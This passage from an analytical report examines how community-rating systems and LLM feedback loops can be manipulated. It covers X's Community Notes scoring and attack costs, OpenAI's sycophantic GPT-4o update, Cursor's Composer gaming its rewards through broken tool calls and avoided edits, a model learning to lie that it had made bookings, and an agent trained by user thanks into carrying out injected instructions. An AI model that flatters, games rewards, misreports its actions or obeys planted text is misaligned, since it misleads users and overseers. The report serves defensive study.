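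Attackers can use the same method to hide notes. Selvam and colleagues found that a few ratings could push many displayed notes below 0.40. X makes this slightly harder by letting some displayed notes fall to 0.39 before it hides them.

### When "Not Helpful" raises the score

Their analysis also showed that a Not Helpful rating can increase a note's quality score. This can happen because, leaving aside the global average and the raters' tendencies, scoring a note means fitting a straight line to its ratings on a graph with the raters' viewpoints along the bottom. The slope of the line is the note's viewpoint, and its height at viewpoint zero is the note's quality.

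Suppose every rater so far has a viewpoint of −0.5 and has given the note a 1. A flat line at height 1 fits these ratings perfectly, so the note's quality is 1. Then someone with a viewpoint of −1 rates the note Not Helpful, which counts as a 0. The line that fits all the ratings now rises from 0 at −1 to 1 at −0.5, a slope of 2, and reaches 2 at viewpoint zero, so the Not Helpful rating has doubled the note's quality.

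In effect, the model fits a trend in which people like the note more the further they are from one extreme, and extends that trend to the centre, where nobody has rated the note.

The penalties make the effect much smaller. With penalties of the size X uses and twenty typical raters at −0.5, the note starts with a score of 0.24. The table shows how one more rating would change that score.

| New rating | New score |
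|---|---|
| Helpful, from viewpoint −1 | 0.25 |
| Not Helpful, from viewpoint −1 | 0.28 |
| Helpful, from viewpoint 1 | 0.36 |

With fewer than eight raters at −0.5, a Not Helpful rating from −1 would lower the score as expected. An attacker with accounts on both sides would rarely use this trick, because a Helpful rating from the opposite side raises the score more. Selvam and colleagues also expect the trick to be the best choice only in rare cases.

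Conversely, Laprevotte shows that a Helpful rating can lower a note's score if the rater is generous or shares the note's viewpoint, because the model subtracts most of the rating as explained by those traits. Suppose that a note with 20 ratings scores exactly 0.40, and that a new Helpful rating counts as only 0.3 after this adjustment. The score drops to about 0.397, and the note no longer qualifies. Someone who doesn't know the formula could therefore lower the score of a note they meant to support.

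### What an attack costs

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of promoting one note as

cost = prediction model + ratings needed × (accounts per rating × cost of an account + cost of a rating)

The estimated cost of the prediction model is almost nothing. Each account needs a verified phone number, which costs about $3 a month, and each rating takes ten seconds of work, which costs about $0.05 at California's minimum wage. With one account per rating, ten ratings cost 10 × ($3 + $0.05) = $30.50.

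This estimate leaves out much of the preparation. Accounts must be at least six months old before they can rate notes, and keeping ten phone numbers for that long would cost $180. Giving each account a history of 100 ratings would add about $50 in labour. The total would still be only about $230, and the attacker could reuse the accounts.

As on Chatbot Arena, making accounts harder to create or ratings harder to submit would also burden honest contributors, and requiring more ratings before showing a note would delay good notes. Selvam and colleagues preferred to increase the number of accounts an attacker needs for each rating that counts, and X has deployed a filter that does this.

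The filter uses ratings from randomly selected contributors whom X asked to rate a note. X calculates the note's score from these ratings alone and withholds the note if this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings. An attacker can read the filter's code but can't choose which accounts X asks. If X asks 1% of contributors, the attacker needs about 100 accounts for each rating in the sample, which would raise the cost from $30.50 to about $3,000.

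The hundredfold increase was calculated, not measured with the filter running on the live site. A new note may have only three or four ratings from randomly chosen contributors, which is too few for a reliable score, so X has to allow a fairly large difference between the two scores or it will withhold good notes by chance.

### What the simulation left out

Selvam and colleagues attacked only the main scoring model, but X also uses other safeguards. It looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, and can discard their ratings or recalculate scores without them. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Both checks make reusing accounts risky, so an attacker who wants to promote many notes may need new accounts for each one. The rule requiring Helpful ratings from both sides adds little protection, because the attacker's accounts already appear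 to come from both sides.

Honest raters could also undo an attack. X delays displaying a note that has just reached Helpful status so that it can gather more ratings, and a displayed note attracts attention. If people then rate the note Not Helpful, it can lose that status. The simulation counts only the ratings needed to cross the threshold once and leaves out any needed to stay above it.

Other simplifications make the attack look harder than it is. Adding the best rating at each step doesn't always find the smallest set of ratings that would work. An attacker could also build up a history of harsh ratings, so that a Helpful rating from the same account would count for more.

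The data in *Gaming Consensus* is from January 2025. According to Laprevotte, X added a second scoring model in late 2025 that can publish notes with fewer ratings. The paper's percentages therefore measure a weakness in one component of the system at one time, and don't show how many notes an attacker could promote on X today.

The paper discloses that four of its seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI and that its lead author was an intern on the same team. Because of these ties, the team could deploy a fix before publishing the attack, but most of the authors also have an interest in presenting the problem as manageable. An independent test of the filter would be more convincing than the cost calculation.

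### Attackers with more accounts and less knowledge

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied a much simpler attack. The attackers rate most notes honestly, but reverse their ratings of helpful notes that favour one side. They only need to be able to recognise those notes. They don't build up false viewpoints, calculate anything or need access to the code or data.

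The team, which has no stated connection with X, ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 20% of raters were attackers, X's algorithm displayed none of the helpful notes on the targeted side and continued to display the others. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters acting as attackers could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

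X removes raters whose judgments match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. This filter worked when there were few attackers, but once there were enough to change the outcomes, their ratings started to look accurate.

The 5% figure would be hard to reach in practice. The real data contained about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 5% would be nearly 58,000 accounts, compared with ten in Selvam and colleagues' cost estimate. The goals are also very different, since Truong and colleagues' attackers rate randomly chosen notes to silence one side across the whole site. They would need far fewer accounts if they targeted a few particular notes.

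Laprevotte also simulated attacks on particular notes. Under X's existing rules, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five coordinated accounts could promote only 4.0% of the notes they targeted. The filter based on randomly chosen raters doesn't prevent suppression, because it can only withhold notes, not restore them.

Making it harder both to suppress notes and to promote them is difficult. Laprevotte proposes also displaying any note whose ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has displayed before. A supporting rating could then never count against a note. Under this rule, one account could suppress only 5.6% of its targets, but five accounts could promote 17.7% of theirs.

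### Publishing the code and the ratings

X says it publishes the algorithm and data so that anyone can audit them. Attackers can also use them at every stage of the attack that Selvam and colleagues describe: to learn how people with different viewpoints rate notes, to find notes close to the threshold, and to rehearse the attack without alerting X. X prohibits such use, but this is unlikely to deter attackers who already intend to break its other rules.

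The two-day delay offers little protection because X waits two weeks before locking a note's status. An attacker can therefore see most of the ratings on a note while there is still time to change the result. The attackers' viewpoints don't have to be exact either. In 99% of cases, moving them by up to 0.15 from the ideal meant the attack needed at most one extra rating.

X's designers expected attackers to read the code. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Jay Baxter, who works on the system and co-wrote *Gaming Consensus*, explains that a system with open data and an open algorithm can't simply add up votes. The sampling filter follows the same reasoning. It relies on chance rather than secrecy, so an attacker who knows exactly how it works still needs many more accounts.

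The case for openness is that outsiders can find flaws and get them fixed. *Gaming Consensus* is only partial evidence for this. The team used public code and data, but most of its members worked or had worked for xAI, and X's staff could have run the same analysis in private. The work of Truong and colleagues and of Laprevotte is better evidence that publication helps outsiders find problems. There is also some evidence that publication leads to changes. According to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, outside criticism of how slowly notes appeared prompted X to test a new scoring method in November 2025.

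Keeping the data secret would make it harder for an attacker to choose vulnerable notes and give accounts convincing viewpoints, but the attack that Truong and colleagues describe would work just as well. They note that Meta and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm without giving outsiders access to their data or code. Attackers can still learn the basic design from X, but independent researchers can't check how well Meta's and TikTok's versions resist manipulation.

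X could also publish each note's ratings only after locking its status. Attackers could then no longer use the data to find notes close to the threshold in time to change their status. Researchers could still audit every decision, though at least two weeks late. The delay would not stop attackers from using older data to learn how people with different viewpoints rate notes. It would also keep outside researchers from exposing a manipulation campaign while it was under way, which could matter most in the last days before an election.

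## What deployed feedback systems have shown

X publishes its ratings and Arena publishes some of its votes, but only a chatbot company can see the clicks it trains on. Outsiders therefore depend on the companies' accounts, and nearly all of those describe people who weren't trying to change a model. Many of these people were probably at level 0 on the knowledge scale.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

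On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. The user reports in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* include one that ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

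OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an update made its model more flattering. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The clicks probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

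This can happen without any change in what users click. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.1 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 0.4 higher. If the main reward has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs reward 0.1, the candid answer scores 0.05 higher overall. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

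OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard tests showed good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Such trials partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to improve. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

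The episode shows that ordinary feedback can help change a model for everyone who uses it, but not that an attacker could do the same. Many honest users mildly prefer agreement, so that preference can affect a large share of the clicks, while an attacker controls only a small share. OpenAI also changed several things at once and published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed to the flattery.

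### Raising the weight on hearts

Meta's experiment with hearts, described at the start of this report, separates the causes better. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. A weight of 0.1 on hearts reduced the helpfulness score by 4%, and a weight of 0.3 reduced it by 16%. Safety scores also fell. Both versions trained on hearts sounded more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

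The reward model behind these results was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that read up to ten turns of a conversation. To check its predictions, the team used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had observed when it tried those versions on real users.

None of the ten versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that the score stays reliable once a chatbot is trained to raise it. The unnecessary goodbyes suggest that the score becomes less reliable. The reward model also seemed poor at telling true answers from false ones, so it would offer little protection if attackers gave hearts to a false claim.

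Han and colleagues also suggest using the score, together with other checks, to block releases that users would like less. Hearts could then influence which version a company releases even if the company never trains the chatbot on them.

Live trials have a similar weakness because hearts are rare. In Meta's calculation, each version answered a million prompts. At the usual rate of one heart per thousand responses, the original would have received about 1,000 hearts and the version with the lower weight about 1,097. About a hundred false hearts could therefore produce the same increase. But Meta assigned users to versions at random, so an attacker's hearts would be spread across all of them unless the attacker could tell the versions apart. The drop in follow-up questions might have made that possible, though this is an inference and Han and colleagues report no such attempt.

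### A smaller role for users' clicks

Another Meta team gave users' reactions less influence. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built models to predict five reactions: a reply within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. The data remained noisy after extensive filtering, so the team based the main reward on comparisons by trained annotators.

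The team used only two of the five predictions, the reply and the thumbs-up, to help select examples for supervised fine-tuning from answers that Meta's own models had written to users' prompts. False thumbs-ups could therefore affect which answers the team selected, but couldn't put an attacker's text directly into the training data. The team considers how to use such reactions well in reinforcement learning an open question.

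Meta also had trouble with reward models trained on annotators' comparisons. It used two groups of these models, one trained on conversations from internal testing and the other on conversations from real users. The models trained on real users' conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but those trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live trial, one measure of engagement fell by 2.9% and the other hardly moved. The team concluded that version 12 had overfitted to its reward model. It now treats a large gap between the two groups, or a new version scoring higher more than 65% of the time, as a warning.

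This check might also catch a broad attack on one of the two data sources, but it would probably miss a narrow one. If an attack affected one prompt in a thousand, and on those prompts the poisoned reward model went from preferring the new version half the time to every time, the overall preference rate would rise by only 0.05 percentage points.

### New versions every few hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, updates its model much more often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with its Composer model, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, and tests the result before releasing it. Users can supply feedback without pressing any button. In one live trial, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied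 follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Training on live use also led Composer to exploit two loopholes in the rewards:

- Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make a broken call, because the discarded example couldn't count against it. Cursor now counts broken calls as failures.
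- Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the fall in edits and changed the reward.

No user had tried to teach the model either habit. The first loophole shows a risk of discarding suspicious data to protect a model. If a filter removes examples of bad behaviour from training, the model receives no penalty for that behaviour.

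### Could a contributor learn from the updates?

Frequent updates might let an attacker who starts at level 1 learn by trial and error which kinds of feedback matter, without seeing the data or the code. The attacker could submit feedback, wait for the next version, check whether its answers had changed, and adjust. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and Meta deployed eight versions of its character model in about nine months. A five-hour cycle allows more than 30 updates a week. The idea that an attacker could learn this way is also an inference, and Cursor's account describes no such attempt.

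The attacker would have trouble telling their own effect from everyone else's. Jackson and colleagues describe the rewards as noisy, and they need large batches of data to make progress. An attacker would also need about 8,100 answers from each version of a model to detect a rise from 5% to 6% in how often it does something, and about 430 from each to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. Both figures assume an 80% chance of detecting the change and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if the attacker detected a rise, the cause might be other users' feedback or a change that Cursor had made.

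Fast updates also help the developer, who can replace a bad version within hours. But a planted behavior that users don't notice could survive many updates. A developer who finds poisoned examples in a fixed dataset can delete them and train again. With continuous training, the most reliable fix is to restore a version from before the attack, which also discards everything the model has learned since.

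Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations. In a team of 50, one person would supply about 2% of the feedback, compared with a negligible share across all of Cursor's users.

### A small group of users

An older experiment suggests that ratings from 2% of users can be enough to change how a model treats them, if they are recognisably different from the rest. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed their problems with a chatbot therapist. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating the others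 properly.

The model could use the information it had about each user to tell the two groups apart, so ratings from the other 98% of users did little to correct its behaviour towards the remaining 2%. The result resembles a backdoor triggered by a type of user, although nobody planted it deliberately. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, but it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations had mixed results. In a separate setting, where the chatbot's booking tool failed, the model learned through training to claim falsely that it had made the booking. The filter stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of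 booking instead.

All the users were simulated, and the main model was small even by 2024 standards. Williams and colleagues list malicious feedback as a possible source of such ratings, but they didn't test an attacker. A group of accounts with a distinctive profile might produce the same effect on purpose, but it would harm other users only if they had the same profile.

### An agent that learns from one person

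Some AI agents learn from a single user, whose feedback makes up the entire dataset. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, studied OpenClaw, a personal agent that can read files and send messages. A simulated user repeatedly asked it to read something and carry out the task described there, then thanked it for doing so. Later, the user asked only for a summary or report of a new text, into which a stranger had inserted a similar task. The agent should have ignored that task, because the user hadn't asked for it.

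The team tested two ways of learning. One updated the model's weights by reinforcement learning. The other kept the weights fixed and had a second language model write short instructions, called skills, for the agent to read in later conversations. Averaged over five tasks, reinforcement learning raised the rate at which the agent followed the stranger's instructions by 3.0 to 39.3 percentage points, depending on the model, and skills raised it by 14.0 to 48.8 points. The largest increase was with skills on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, where the rate rose from 4.7% to 53.5% after 12 conversations per task.

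The stranger never tampered with the feedback and only needed to know what kinds of tasks people commonly give their agents. The user's thanks were honest, since the agent had done what the user asked, but the agent didn't learn from them that it should carry out such tasks only when the user asks. One of the skills was to carry out every instruction in a file exactly once, with no mention of permission.

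The team tested this explanation with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, that learned through skills. The table shows how often the agent created a file requested only in the inserted text.

| Conversations the agent learned from | Unauthorised files created |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 12 with thanks for carrying out a file's instructions on request | 35.8% |
| The same 12 requests, with criticism for carrying out the instructions | 0% |
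| The 12 with thanks, plus 12 with thanks for reading files that contained no instructions | 35.0% |
| The 12 with thanks, plus 12 with thanks for reading a file and leaving its instructions alone | 5.8% |

The last two rows bear on the earlier question of whether honest data dilutes an attack. Doubling the feedback with unrelated conversations made almost no difference, but adding the same number of conversations that contradicted the bad lesson removed most of it. The test used one task, one model and very little data, and the agent learned from written instructions rather than through weight changes, so preference training may not give the same numbers. But the result fits the theory that honest data protects a model only when it concerns the same behaviour.

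In a separate test, marking where outside text begins and ends and telling the agent to check for permission reduced the attack's success rate from 95% to 37.5% after reinforcement learning, and from 97.5% to 47.5% with skills. The original agent had never followed the inserted instruction in that test, so a safety check before release can become out of date as soon as an agent starts learning from its user.

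### Annotators who contradict themselves

Dishonest labels are hard to find partly because honest people are inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where the same person had rated the same or nearly the same text more than once. One annotator rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness in one wording and 0 in another.

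These errors didn't cancel out. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

That figure doesn't mean 18.6% of the original verdicts were wrong. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 can hardly contradict themselves, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the limits of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

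The finding still matters for detecting attacks, because an attacker who marks harmful text as harmless errs in the same direction as many honest but inconsistent annotators. Background checks wouldn't tell them apart, since the annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. Screening out inconsistent annotators might even help the attacker, who can lie about the same items in the same way every time. If four of 70 annotators are attackers and the developer removes the 20 least consistent, all of them honest, the attackers' share rises from 5.7% to 8%.

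Noise also makes damage harder to measure. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of answers. When they tested a reward model on one randomly chosen label per pair, training appeared to improve its accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators had agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. Testing on single labels could presumably also hide a loss of about four points caused by poisoned labels.

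Collecting more labels reduces random errors but not a bias that many people share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about stress, which they suggest could shift the judgments of many annotators working under the same conditions. They propose ways to test the idea but haven't measured the effect. The same arithmetic applies to attackers. Suppose that 15% of the labels come from attackers who always choose answer B, and that the other annotators prefer answer A 55% of the time. A then wins only about 47% of the comparisons, however many labels the developer collects.

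### Deliberate attacks

None of the company accounts and papers discussed here documents a case in which someone deliberately changed a deployed language model through ratings or reactions. That doesn't prove it has never happened. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial but identify no organised campaign. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulation of feedback interfaces as a threat companies should monitor but reports no incident. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* has been shown only in the laboratory.

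The best-known case of users corrupting a live chatbot is Microsoft's Tay in 2016. According to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because interactions with trolls had led it to post offensive tweets. The trolls influenced Tay by talking to it, not by rating its answers, so the case shows that people will try to corrupt a chatbot but provides little evidence about false ratings.

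Tay and the flattering GPT-4o were easy to notice because their behaviour was public or common. A narrow attack might be almost invisible. If a model said "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, someone who read 100 of them would have a 94% chance of seeing at least one example. If a planted claim about a small company appeared in one response out of a million, someone who read 10,000 responses would have only a 1% chance of seeing it. To find the claim, the developer would need a reason to suspect it and would then have to ask the model about that company.

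Even a model's obvious habit can be hard to trace to its source. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a reward, unrelated to users' ratings, that made the company's models mention goblins and similar creatures too often. Although OpenAI had full access to its rewards and training data, it had already started training its next model, GPT-5.5, by the time it found the cause. Employees who tested that model noticed the same habit. Outsiders who noticed a strange answer would find it much harder to tell whether it came from false feedback, an honest bias or an error in training.

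### What companies disclose

The table compares what the four accounts reveal about how each company handles feedback.

| Product | Feedback | Weight | Filters and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, as described by OpenAI | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | No figures | None described for the clicks |
| Meta AI, as described by Han and colleagues | Hearts | 0.1 or 0.3, against 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety | No major filtering |
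| Meta's characters, as described by Nie and colleagues | Replies and thumbs-up | Secondary to annotators' comparisons | Privacy and safety filters, removal of similar prompts, at most 3% of conversations from one character |
| Composer, as described by Jackson and colleagues | Users' responses to its work | No figures | Tests before each release, but no filter for dishonest feedback described |

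The limits on Meta's characters would probably hinder an attacker, although the team introduced them to make the data more varied. The 3% limit would stop one character from dominating the data, but an attacker could create several characters. None of the four accounts mentions a limit on how much feedback one user can contribute.

These descriptions are enough to bring a reader to level 1, but outsiders can't use them to estimate how many accounts an attack would need. For that, a company would have to publish how many people supply feedback, what fraction of that feedback reaches training, and the largest share that can come from one account. An attacker could use those figures to plan a budget, but a strict limit per account would still work if published.
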